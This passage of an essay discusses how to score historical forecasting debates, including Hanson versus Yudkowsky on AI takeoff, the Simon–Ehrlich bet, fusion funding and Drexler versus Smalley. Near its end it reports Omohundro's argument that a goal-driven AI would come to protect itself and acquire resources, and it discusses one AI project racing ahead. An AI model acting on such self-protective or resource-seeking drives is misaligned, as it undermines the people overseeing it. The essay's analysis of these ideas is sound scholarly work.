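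The two questions about sharing bear on whether one project could get far ahead of the others. In 2008 AI researchers used many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky expected knowledge and improvements to stay mostly within the system that produced them. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms before one becomes standard. Most of the field has since adopted neural networks, largely of a single type, the transformer. Developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and an improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text.

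Yudkowsky made an unusually strong claim about computing power, estimating that a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson wrote less about the subject, but he credited most advances in AI to cheaper hardware that let researchers apply old methods more vigorously. 1a3orn considers this close to a description of deep learning, the training of large neural networks that has driven progress since 2012. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used for training runs doubled about every six months.

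How much this should count depends on how the scorer reads Yudkowsky. If his view gave such growth a 5 per cent chance and Hanson's gave it 60 per cent, Hanson earns 3.6 bits. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he could not rule out a large agency running an AI project on huge amounts of hardware from the start. If the scorer raises Yudkowsky's figure to 30 per cent for that reason, and gives Hanson only 40 per cent because his remarks were brief, Hanson earns just 0.4 bits.

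Hanson wins three of the five calls, but someone guessing at random would do at least as well half the time. The two calls on sharing also rest mainly on one assumption, that AI designs would converge. If they are counted as one claim, the two men are tied at two each. The verdict then depends on how the claims are weighted, and 1a3orn thought computing power was a little more important than Cyc.

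### Predictions that are harder to call

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need the knowledge people have built up over centuries. Hanson thought it would need a great deal, while Yudkowsky thought a system with the right design could work most of it out for itself. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his view. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that specialised tools could make quick progress without such knowledge.

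The language models that followed learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better. 1a3orn would give Hanson a fraction of a point if these models are a better guide to future AI than AlphaGo Zero, and would otherwise lean towards Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate that a single design would work across many fields. As he remembers it, he told Hanson that people can design cars although no part of the brain evolved to do so. He thinks GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, showed that he was right and even too cautious. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The closest claim was Yudkowsky's view that only a few deep insights, perhaps about ten, separated AI from human-level ability, while Hanson expected progress to come from thousands of small ones. Events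 look more like Hanson's view if that dispute was about how many improvements AI would need, but more like Yudkowsky's if it was about how simple a successful design would be.

This shows why a scorer should work from what people wrote at the time and not from their later summaries. Yudkowsky may have made the remark about cars elsewhere, but a scorer who credits him with it must find the text and also search for similar remarks by Hanson.

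1a3orn thought Hanson had probably done a little better, but could see arguments for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The scoring also led 1a3orn to favour Hanson's policy of relying on ideas that have already predicted things successfully, such as economic ideas. There is little evidence for that policy beyond the predictions about sharing, and Hanson also made the mistake of backing Cyc.

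### What readers disputed

Readers on LessWrong challenged even the supposedly easy calls. Two commenters would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing what systems have learned. One said developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and discard what earlier ones learned, which would surprise someone who believed Hanson. The other thought it nearly impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's output. Defenders of the original call cited research that combined models by averaging their weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, but this generally requires the models to have shared the early part of their training.

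That restriction helps Yudkowsky. He wrote that AIs with the same design and programmers might be able to share knowledge "with a fair amount of work". Sharing has proved easier than he suggested, but he did not rule it out, so this point is closer than the table implies. If it went to him, he would lead three to two.

1a3orn had said that the most likely mistake would be to miss an important statement, and 1a3orn seems to have missed one. Hanson had predicted that AI able to use Cyc's database would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models proved him wrong. He had also dismissed the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design as "pure fantasy". His prediction about Cyc is more precise than most of those in the table because it names two events and puts them in order. Adding it as a sixth call would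 tie the score at three each, although it overlaps with the existing call on Cyc.

Others disputed the verdict on computing power. One commenter thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would have sped up progress more than sending back modern chips. Another pointed out that people can run a language model on a laptop, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The reply was that such small models are much weaker than the largest ones and can't be trained on the same laptop, which matters because long-term learning is a big part of intelligence. Neither argument shows that Yudkowsky's estimate was right, since he meant a mind of about human ability on a 2008 desktop. But the first suggests that algorithms and computing power were both necessary, which makes it hard to say which mattered more.

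Before 1a3orn's review, Yudkowsky had said that recent AI needed enormous computing power largely because of "cognitive limitations of the researchers", and that smarter people could have done it with less. This may be true, but no amount of progress through larger computers could count against it, so a scorer can't give him credit for it until someone builds a comparable system with much less computing power. He has also said that events have supported his side of the debate as a whole more than Hanson's.

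Even a stated probability can be hard to establish. A commenter objected to 1a3orn's figure of less than 1 per cent for Hanson's estimate of the chance of AI doom. As the commenter remembered it, Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30 per cent. 1a3orn then replaced the figure with a note that Hanson's estimate was perhaps somewhat lower than Yudkowsky's and that the two seemed to define doom differently. The difference between 1 and 30 per cent is a factor of 30, or almost 5 bits, which is more than any of the five calls would plausibly score.

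Comparing only two people can also hide a third view that was more accurate than both. Yudkowsky had criticised Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for arguing that AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. Kurzweil and Moravec's approach may have predicted the following decade better than either debater's, even if their dates were wrong. Deep learning seems to have surprised both debaters. Hanson doubted that feeding data into one general design could work, and Yudkowsky, according to a reader who otherwise preferred his side, dismissed simple neural networks made powerful by their size.

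### The claim that remains unsettled

The evidence in 1a3orn's review ends in 2023, and the central disagreement was still unsettled in October 2026. No AI had made the leap Yudkowsky described. This counts against him only slightly, because he gave no date and said nobody knew even the decade. It would be clearer evidence against him if AI took many years to greatly surpass people and competing projects stayed close together throughout.

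If developers keep buying more computing power, that continues a trend for which Hanson has already received credit, so counting it again would exaggerate his lead. A highly capable system trained on modest hardware would be new evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

AI's role in AI research also does little to distinguish the two views, because both men expected machines to help improve machines. If Yudkowsky's view implied a 90 per cent chance of this and Hanson's implied 80 per cent, seeing it happen would favour Yudkowsky's view by less than 0.2 bits. Who benefits matters more. Evidence would count against Hanson's view if one developer's AI sped up its research and the developer's lead kept growing, and against Yudkowsky's if rivals soon matched each advance.

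### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich signed a contract, which avoided the kind of argument readers have had over what Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted. Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, believed that a growing population would exhaust the planet's resources. Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that shortages would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. He challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by then.

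Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more in real terms on 29 September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. The bet would be void if the United States was at war on the settlement date.

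All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. People sometimes divide this sum by the original $1,000, which exaggerates the fall in the basket's price because the cheque was in 1990 dollars. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) puts the fall at more than 50 per cent, but the real fall was about 36 per cent. According to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), the metals that cost $1,000 in 1980 cost $1,003.93 in 1990, while prices in general rose by 57.4 per cent. The basket would have had to cost about $1,574 to keep its real value. The cheque exactly fits a general price rise of 58 per cent, since $1,580 minus $1,003.93 is $576.07.

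Simon clearly won the bet, but whether the result supports his theory is much less clear, because metal prices depend on many other things. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) lists the business cycle, political upheaval in producing regions, cartels and speculation. Some of the fall did come from the kind of invention that Simon expected. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes copper's fall to a new extraction method. But tin and tungsten fell much further than copper, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. A year before the bet ended, both nickel and chromium were more expensive than in 1980, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

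### Running the bet again

To find out whether Simon was lucky, Kiel and colleagues reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. They imagined buying equal dollar amounts of the five metals at the start of each period and compared the inflation-adjusted prices at the end. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 84 possible 25-year bets. The decade he actually bet on was one of his 15 worst.

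These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the period from 1951 to 1961, so the 99 results contain only about as much information as ten or eleven separate decades. If each man had an even chance in each of ten decades, Ehrlich would still win at least six of them 38 per cent of the time. The study gives good reason to doubt that one decade proves much, but it doesn't show that Ehrlich had the better side of the bet.

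Other reruns gave different answers:

| Study | How the bet was rerun | Simon's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Whole basket, real prices, every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 | 38.4% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, real prices, decade by decade since 1900 | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?* | Whole basket, priced in hours of work, every ten-year period from 1900 to 2019 | 54.2% |
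| The same study | As above, leaving out war years | 69.9% |

Pooley and Tupy divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. Because pay rose faster than prices in general, this makes the metals look cheaper over time than adjusting for inflation does. It is a sensible way to test whether people can afford more metal, but Simon and Ehrlich's contract specified that they were betting on prices adjusted for inflation.

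Their treatment of war also favors Simon. They used the contract's war clause to exclude 37 of the 110 periods, counting Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars. By their percentages, Ehrlich would have won about three-quarters of those 37.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analysed the bet as an investment. Simon had in effect sold Ehrlich's five metals short, so he profited if their prices fell. By letting Ehrlich choose only a few metals, he risked those few rising even if resources in general became cheaper. He should have insisted on as many materials as possible. Emmett and Grabowski also simulated the same bet many times and found that Simon would win 37 per cent of the time, a result quoted in *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

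The likelihood ratio limits how much Simon's win can support his theory. If the theory had guaranteed a win, and a forecaster with no theory had given him a 37 per cent chance, the ratio would be 1 / 0.37. That is worth 1.4 bits, about as much as the single invented claim at the start of this section. A realistic version of his theory would score lower, because it allowed for temporary price rises and so did not guarantee a win.

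Ehrlich's theory could lose by more, depending on how strongly it implied that prices would rise within ten years. If it implied a 10 per cent chance of a fall and Simon's implied 70 per cent, the result favours Simon's by 2.8 bits. If the figures were 35 and 60 per cent, the margin is only 0.8 bits. The contract settled who owed money, but neither man stated a probability, so a scorer has to reconstruct both probabilities, as for Hanson and Yudkowsky.

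Ten years was also a short time to test either view. Simon's original offer concerned prices "in the long run", and Ehrlich expected scarcity to get worse over time. Our World in Data found that real prices of the five metals had changed little since 1900, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. That is better evidence for Simon than the bet was, because Ehrlich's theory implies that such an increase would make these metals much scarcer.

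Ehrlich also made predictions closer to his main concern. In 1968 he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death during the 1970s. Reason reports that the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. The starvation forecast gave a date and a number without hedging, so its failure counts against him more than the price of tungsten does.

The environmental writer Donella Meadows quotes Ehrlich as saying, after he lost, that the bet "doesn't mean anything" and that the price of the metals was a minor point. He worried most about the planet's declining ability to absorb the effects of human activity. He may have been right that metals were a poor measure, but he had chosen them and agreed to the terms.

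### The bets that Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets about the years from 1994 to 2004. They predicted, for example, a warmer world, more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland per person and more deaths from AIDS. Simon declined, saying it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents would bet only on the weather or the condition of the track.

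Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won if Simon had accepted the bets. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call, according to the results Bryan Caplan quotes in *Truth Serum*. With the bets extended to the latest available data, Simon would have won three and his opponents nine. Deaths from AIDS, for instance, had risen as predicted and then fallen sharply.

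Several of the 11 wins that seem to reverse the first bet are weak evidence about who was right. Caplan points out that Simon should have expected to lose many of these bets if his view of the world was correct. Richer people burn less firewood, so firewood per person should fall as poor countries develop. A growing population almost automatically means less cropland per person, even if farmers produce more food. If both theories gave such an outcome a 90 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the win provides zero bits of evidence.

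Simon preferred to bet on direct measures of human welfare, and Desrochers and colleagues checked those too. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and the food supply per person also grew. Simon would have lost on only one of his measures, skin cancer. But he had chosen measures that were already improving, just as Ehrlich and Schneider had chosen trends that were already getting worse. Caplan argues that a bet is informative because both sides accept the measure in advance. Neither side accepted the other's list, so the fairest use of these results is to look for items on which the two theories led to different predictions.

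### Why the wager is a borderline case

Simon and Ehrlich's dispute meets several of the requirements for a historical debate. They were named opponents who published their arguments and made conflicting predictions. They also disagreed about innovation, since Simon expected inventors to overcome shortages and Ehrlich did not think they could keep up.

But neither man was predicting what a particular technology would do or when it would arrive. A sampling frame built from lists of technologies would probably omit this debate, and a researcher who added it by hand would be choosing it for its fame. Kiel and colleagues note that the story appears in most textbooks on environmental economics.

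The result also does not clearly support either side of a present-day debate. Simon was optimistic about technology and sceptical about catastrophe. People who expect AI to bring great prosperity could claim him as a forerunner, but so could people who doubt that it will bring disaster, including some who doubt it will change much at all. A study of transformative technologies can use the wager as a model for writing precise terms, but should leave its result out of the main count.

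## When we do not know how hard people tried

Researchers need to separate two unknowns, forecasting effort and development effort. Forecasting effort is the time, evidence and care that a predictor put into a prediction. One side of an old debate may have studied the question for years while the other answered without preparation. Development effort is the money and work that people later spent on building the technology, which may have received billions of dollars or almost nothing.

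A comparison with a past debate can mislead if we do not know how carefully people made their predictions or whether anyone funded the technology. If the enthusiasts of 1960 were guessing and today's enthusiasts are not, a poor record from 1960 is weak evidence about today. And if nobody funded a technology, its absence does not prove that the sceptics understood it better.

### Karnofsky's argument from low effort

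Karnofsky relied on a difference in forecasting effort when he drew his lesson from Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. His argument has five steps.

1. The three writers put in "extremely little effort". They gave no probabilities and few reasons, and he saw no sign that they had collected evidence or weighed arguments.
2. They still did passably. Between about a third and a half of their judged predictions came true, and many of those were not obvious.
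3. People who forecast transformative AI have made at least a moderate effort. They have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, and practised expressing their uncertainty as probabilities.
4. More effort produces better forecasts.
5. Forecasts of transformative AI therefore deserve considerably more weight than the three writers' predictions.

The first step is Karnofsky's impression of the texts, but a short text may rest on long preparation. Clarke had explained in 1945 how satellites in a fixed position above the Earth could relay radio signals, and he later wrote a book about predicting technology. Asimov was a trained biochemist who wrote a great deal about science. If the three did think hard, their results already reflect that effort, and we have less reason to expect today's forecasters to do better.

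The last step also holds only if the old and new questions are about equally hard. Forecasters may spend thousands of hours on a question because it is unusually difficult, and more hours cannot produce evidence that does not exist yet. A year spent studying a fair coin, for example, would not help a team predict the next toss. Karnofsky accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much the extra work helps.

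Karnofsky also has a fallback argument that does not need the fourth step. He thinks forecasts of transformative AI are worth taking seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's. This is easier to defend, but Heinlein's record gives it very little support. By Karnofsky's count, Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right, leaving out an ambiguous one. Someone who trusts a forecast that little may still want to prepare for it because the consequences would be so large, but that reasoning depends on the stakes and would apply to many other alarming forecasts with equally poor support.

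### Luu's reply

Luu disputes both that the writers did well and that the newer work is much better. On the first point, he objects that Karnofsky excluded ambiguous claims and near misses from the calculation, although near misses should count as misses. Arb had put the two in one category, so the totals alone don't show how many there were of each. If all of them counted as misses, Asimov's overall success rate would fall from 44 to 35 per cent. Luu would also have refused to score some of the predictions counted as successes, such as the statement that people "may well" make full use of the computer's power to foster creativity, because no outcome could contradict it.

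Luu's second objection concerns the report based on comparisons with biology that Karnofsky defended against Yudkowsky. The report runs to hundreds of pages and contains a complex model, but Luu argues, drawing on an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, that its answer depends mainly on how much computing power a dollar will buy in future. The model gives transformative AI a 34 per cent chance if hardware stops improving and an 88 per cent chance if computing is unlimited and free. The report's appendix forecasts about a million-fold improvement and describes a ten-thousand-fold improvement as conservative. According to Luu, someone without deep expertise in computer hardware chose those figures without any basis.

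When a model's decisive input is a guess, work on the rest of the model cannot make the result more certain than that guess. Luu would respect a plain guess of 80 per cent more, because nobody would mistake it for a measurement. He goes too far, since a model that identifies its decisive input gives critics something to check. A chip designer can dispute a hardware forecast but can do little with an overall hunch. Luu is still right that readers should judge how much effort went into the weakest important input, which the length of the report does not show.

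Other forecasters in Luu's review also did visible research but predicted inaccurately. Michio Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years for *Visions* (1997), for which Luu gave him a score of 3 per cent. Alvin Toffler spent five years visiting universities and laboratories before he published *Future Shock* in 1970, but Luu thought he tended to pick trends that were about to stop.

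Steve Yegge, by contrast, had only the first prediction in mind when he began his 2004 essay of ten predictions about computing, and he added the others as they occurred to him. Even so, Luu judged half of them correct. Yegge spent little time on each prediction but had worked in the industry for years. Most of his predictions also covered only the next five to ten years, which probably made them easier to get right.

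Luu says that much of what later happened in computing seemed obvious from inside Google. By 2010, for example, the company's data should have made clear that most successful applications would be designed for phones first. But inside knowledge was not enough for Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share. Luu thinks Ballmer had information as good as that of the Microsoft leaders whose foresight Luu admires. These cases suggest that knowledge of a field can matter more than hours spent on a forecast, but they can't show how often it does, because Luu chose his accurate predictors from memory.

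### Does effort pay?

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), an older study, found no such advantage for specialists. It compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

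Specialists may know more than other people but be right no more often, if they attempt harder predictions. Suppose specialists are right about 60 per cent of easy predictions and 30 per cent of hard ones, and other people are right about 50 and 20 per cent. If specialists make 30 easy predictions and 70 hard ones, they get 39 out of 100 right. If the others make 70 easy predictions and 30 hard ones, they get 41 right. The specialists score worse overall even though they are better at both kinds of prediction. A fair test has to compare people on the same questions, or at least on questions of similar difficulty.

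Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Asimov's record shows the same gap. Going by Karnofsky's counts, Asimov was right in 73 per cent of the clear-cut cases about what technology could do, but in only 32 per cent of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky considers the purely technical predictions the most relevant to AI. But a claim that AI will transform society is also about effects, so the lower figure matters at least as much.

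The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, organised one of the most elaborate forecasting exercises of the period, and Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the results in 1964. The exercise used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. The organisers summarise the answers, along with the reasons for extreme ones, and the experts then reconsider their own. This is meant to stop the most senior or eloquent person from deciding the result. According to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), 82 experts took part and many of their predictions came true, including that of artificial organs, which now keep people alive.

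Mullins counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened close to the predicted date, and reached a less favourable result. Of the 61 RAND forecasts that the team could check, 10 or 11 succeeded. (Mullins's table lists 11 successes but gives a rate of 16.4 per cent, which fits 10.) Either count gives a success rate below the 21 per cent that Mullins estimated for guessing, but that estimate is doubtful and the difference is small enough to be due to luck.

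The two accounts are compatible because an event can happen earlier or later than predicted. Of Mullins's 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from RAND, 19 concerned events that had happened at some time. These events happened, on average, about six years earlier than the experts had expected. The experts were therefore too cautious about many events that happened, but they also predicted many that had no recorded date. Some of the early dates may reflect misreadings of the forecasts.

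We cannot tell from either check whether the effort helped, since nobody asked a second group to answer RAND's questions quickly. We also do not know how much of the effort came from the forecasters. The organisers worked hard on the procedure, but critics of Delphi complained that it accepted snap judgements on complex questions. More care might at least have produced clearer forecasts. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be.

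The best evidence that repeated effort improves answers comes from experiments in which the same people answered the same questions more than once. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey reported that accuracy rose from round to round on questions whose answers RAND's researchers could check. Opinions also moved closer together, mainly between the first and second rounds. But the participants had seen a summary of the group's opinions, so extra time to think may not explain all of the improvement. The questions also had answers that someone could look up, so the results may not carry over to predictions about technology in 30 years. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that better-designed questionnaires should replace it.

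Extra work can also make forecasts worse. Mullins cites a study by Carbone and colleagues in which experts made quantitative forecasts less accurate by reviewing and adjusting them. The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong found that experts who reached a judgement together did markedly worse than a plain average of separate opinions, although meeting takes more effort than averaging.

Karnofsky's fourth step is therefore plausible for some kinds of work, such as collecting data on a trend, but these studies give no reason to trust a long-range forecast more because more hours went into it. Even Open Philanthropy, whose staff have been trained to judge their own confidence, describes its long-range forecasts as something it may learn from later. Until such forecasts can be checked, a cautious reader would trust careful AI forecasts about as much as the better casual ones, and would trust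 them more only for specific improvements known to increase accuracy.

### Measuring effort from the page

Researchers can rarely find out how long a dead author spent on a prediction. They can record signs of effort in what the author published:

| Sign of effort | What the coder records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words about this claim, compared with similar texts in the same kind of publication | Some authors are long-winded |
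| Stated reasons | Number of separate reasons given for the claim | Reasons may be added after the author has decided |
| Cited data | None, figures without a source, or figures with a source | The figures may not bear on the claim |
| Replies to critics | Share of the published objections that the author answered | An author nobody criticised has nothing to answer |
| Revision | Whether the author changed the claim, and gave a reason, before the outcome was known | Authors may revise to follow fashion |

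The coders must do this before anyone resolves the claims, and different people should resolve them. An assistant can first remove the author's name and replace the name of the technology with "the device". Coders will sometimes recognise the subject anyway, since a passage about wings and engines is obviously about aircraft, and they should note when they do. As when marking claims, two coders should work separately on at least a sample of the texts.

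Only material published before the outcome should count as evidence of effort. Archives keep the notebooks and letters of people who turned out to be right, so a researcher who used private papers would find more evidence of effort for them than for people who were wrong. Where a sign of effort is missing because the text is lost, the coder should write "unknown" instead of zero.

Kaku's book would probably score high on several of these signs and Yegge's essay low, even though Yegge's essay was more accurate. The coder should therefore record background knowledge separately, for example as the number of years the author had worked in the field. The field matters too. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain why from their data. If people also wrote longer reports about computers,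 effort would seem to improve accuracy even if it had no effect.

Comparing the two sides of each debate avoids that problem, because both sides faced the same question. If the side that clearly tried harder was right in 36 of 60 debates, or 60 per cent, the result would be encouraging but inconclusive, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. Finding no difference would still be useful, because it would remove the main reason for discounting a poor record on the ground that earlier forecasters didn't try.

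### Fusion and the money that never came

Development effort causes a different problem, because a forecaster may be right about what is possible and wrong about what anyone will pay for. Clarke suggested in 1960 that factories running on cheap fusion power might extract metals from the sea before the end of the century. Arb marked this wrong, which is fair because Clarke set no condition about funding. The planners of the American fusion programme, however, did make their forecast conditional on funding.

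Fusion reactors are meant to produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for reactors that hold the hot fuel in place with magnets. It set out five levels of funding and the expected results of each. With the maximum useful effort, a demonstration power plant could be running in 1990. Three slower programmes would produce one in 1993, 1998 or 2005. If spending stayed level, a practical plant might never be built.

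Congress passed a law in 1980 that aimed for a demonstration fusion plant around the end of the century, but it did not provide the money. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and the energy crisis lost its urgency. After inflation, American spending on magnetic fusion dropped below even the level at which planners had warned that a plant might never be built.

No demonstration plant was running by 2005. A scorer who looked only at the dates would record four failed predictions, although nobody met the conditions for any of them. The fifth prediction fits what happened, but it deserves little credit because "might never" sets no date by which it could fail.

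### Three ways to mark an unfunded prediction

Take the claim "possible within 20 years if funded", and suppose the funding never came. The scorer can treat the claim as void, as a failed forecast of funding, or as untested. (In formal logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but scoring it that way would reward anyone who attached an impossible condition to a prediction.)

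The researcher drops void claims from the study and counts a failed forecast of funding as a miss. Untested claims stay in the sample but count as neither right nor wrong, and the researcher reports what the hit rate would have been if they had all come true and if they had all failed.

Suppose enthusiasts made 80 claims and sceptics denied every one. Of the 80 claims, 60 were not conditional on funding, and 27 of those came true. The other 20 were conditional on funding that never came.

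| Mark for the 20 unfunded claims | Enthusiasts' hit rate | Sceptics' hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Void | 27 of 60 (45%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Failed forecast of funding | 27 of 80 (34%) | 53 of 80 (66%) |
| Untested | 45%, but anywhere from 34% to 59% if funded | 55%, but anywhere from 41% to 66% if funded |

Counting the unfunded claims as failures widens the sceptics' lead from 10 percentage points to more than 30, without any new evidence about the technologies. If all 20 would have succeeded with funding, the enthusiasts would have been ahead by 18 points. Reporting only a single figure of 45 per cent for the enthusiasts would hide that a quarter of their claims were never tested.

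How to mark a prediction depends on what the predictor wrote. Voiding it makes sense when both sides accepted the condition in advance, as with the war clause in Simon and Ehrlich's contract. Without such an agreement, voiding lets people make bold claims at no risk by adding "if funded". If someone also predicted that the money would come and it did not, the scorer should record that as a separate, failed forecast. A sceptic who wrote "nobody will pay for this" then deserves credit. The fusion planners did not predict which budget Congress would choose, so their four dated forecasts belong in the untested group.

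The scorer also needs to decide beforehand how much money counts as funding. Otherwise an enthusiast can always say after a failure that the support was inadequate. For fusion, the plan gives figures that the scorer can adjust for inflation and compare with actual budgets. Where an author wrote only "with adequate support", the scorer could use cost estimates from the time or, if there were none, mark the claim as too vague.

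Untested claims may also differ from tested ones in how likely they were to succeed. Funders often stop paying for a project because its early results disappoint them. If that happened here, the projects they continued were the more promising ones, and the 45 per cent hit rate would be too high an estimate for the 20 unfunded claims. The rate may be a better estimate where funding stopped for an unrelated reason, such as cheap oil. The researcher should therefore use documents from the time to record why funding stopped.

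Some projects receive enough money to test part of a prediction. The United States built a large experimental fusion reactor at Princeton, which started up in 1982. One goal was to release as much fusion power as the heating put into the fuel, but the reactor never did. This is modest evidence that the planners were too optimistic about the technology, though their dates for a power plant remain untested.

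### Drexler and Smalley

Claims about molecular assemblers hardly got even a partial test. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines far smaller than a cell that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines would never exist. He argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so there would not be enough room for all the fingers needed to control a reaction, and that the atoms being moved would stick to the fingers.

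Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, already bring molecules together in the right positions without them. In their 2003 exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler replied that biology proved only the general principle and that his machines would work differently. They did not settle the matter, and Smalley died in 2005.

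Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described, but this is only weak evidence for Smalley's view that they are impossible, because hardly anyone has paid for a serious attempt. The US government's nanotechnology programme, which began around the time of the dispute, spent its money mainly on new materials, electronics and medicine. The chance of seeing no assemblers by now might be 98 per cent if they are possible but nobody funds them, and is 100 per cent if they are impossible. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.98, or about 0.03 bits of evidence for Smalley's view. If governments had spent heavily for 20 years, and Drexler's view had implied an even chance of success by now, the absence of assemblers would have provided a full bit.

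Smalley may also have affected the test himself. He was a leading advocate of the government programme, and his opinion that assemblers were impossible gave officials a reason not to fund them. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, by contrast, provoked Szilard to look for a method. If a sceptic helped decide what was funded, a researcher should mark the central claim as untested and look for narrower claims that other people's experiments have settled. One such claim is that a tool can pick up a single atom and release it where the operator wants. Researchers at IBM had done this with xenon atoms on a cold metal surface by 1990, though xenon hardly reacts with anything, which avoids much of the stickiness that worried Smalley.

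## When we do not know what people were trying to do

A scorer who treats every statement about the future as a forecast will misjudge people who had another aim. An engineer who warns that a bridge may collapse has not failed if the owner then strengthens it and it stands. Weak incentives for accuracy make old predictions less reliable, but people can have good reasons to put another aim ahead of accuracy.

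### Six aims

Each aim tends to affect the wording of a statement, and therefore the kind of error that a scorer will find.

| Aim | Usual effect on the wording | Apparent error if scored as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ranges, probabilities and modest claims | Small, partly because the author avoids hard questions |
| Warning | Stress on the worst outcome, often without a probability | Too gloomy |
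| Persuasion | Confidence and few caveats | Too extreme, in whichever direction helps the author's side |
| Fund-raising | Large benefits within a period that a funder will wait | Too hopeful and too early |
| Entertainment | Vivid, surprising detail | Many misses on details |
| Exploring possibilities | "Could", and several futures that exclude one another | Mostly wrong, since at most one of them can happen |

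Most texts mix these aims. Scientists who apply for a grant may believe every word of the application and still choose their most hopeful beliefs to put in it. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes him in an Open Philanthropy study of past AI forecasts. Winston's admission is good evidence that fund-raising affected the field's predictions, but it does not show which ones.

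### When to score a warning or a scenario

Warnings that are worth giving often turn out to be false alarms. For example, a precaution that costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 in 20. An adviser who gives warnings when the chance is just above that level will raise about 19 false alarms for every real one, and the advice will still have been good. A researcher can test such an adviser only against a stated probability. Of the events that the adviser put at 5 per cent, about one in 20 should have happened. A warning that "this could happen", with no probability or date, is too vague to score.

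Replacing "could" with "will" turns a warning into a forecast. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) illustrate the difference with a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that an AI built for almost any goal, even winning at chess, would come to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Armstrong and colleagues found strong support for the claim that an AI could develop such drives, but thought further assumptions were needed to show that AIs generally would. They rated the paper much higher as a warning than as a statement of what must happen.

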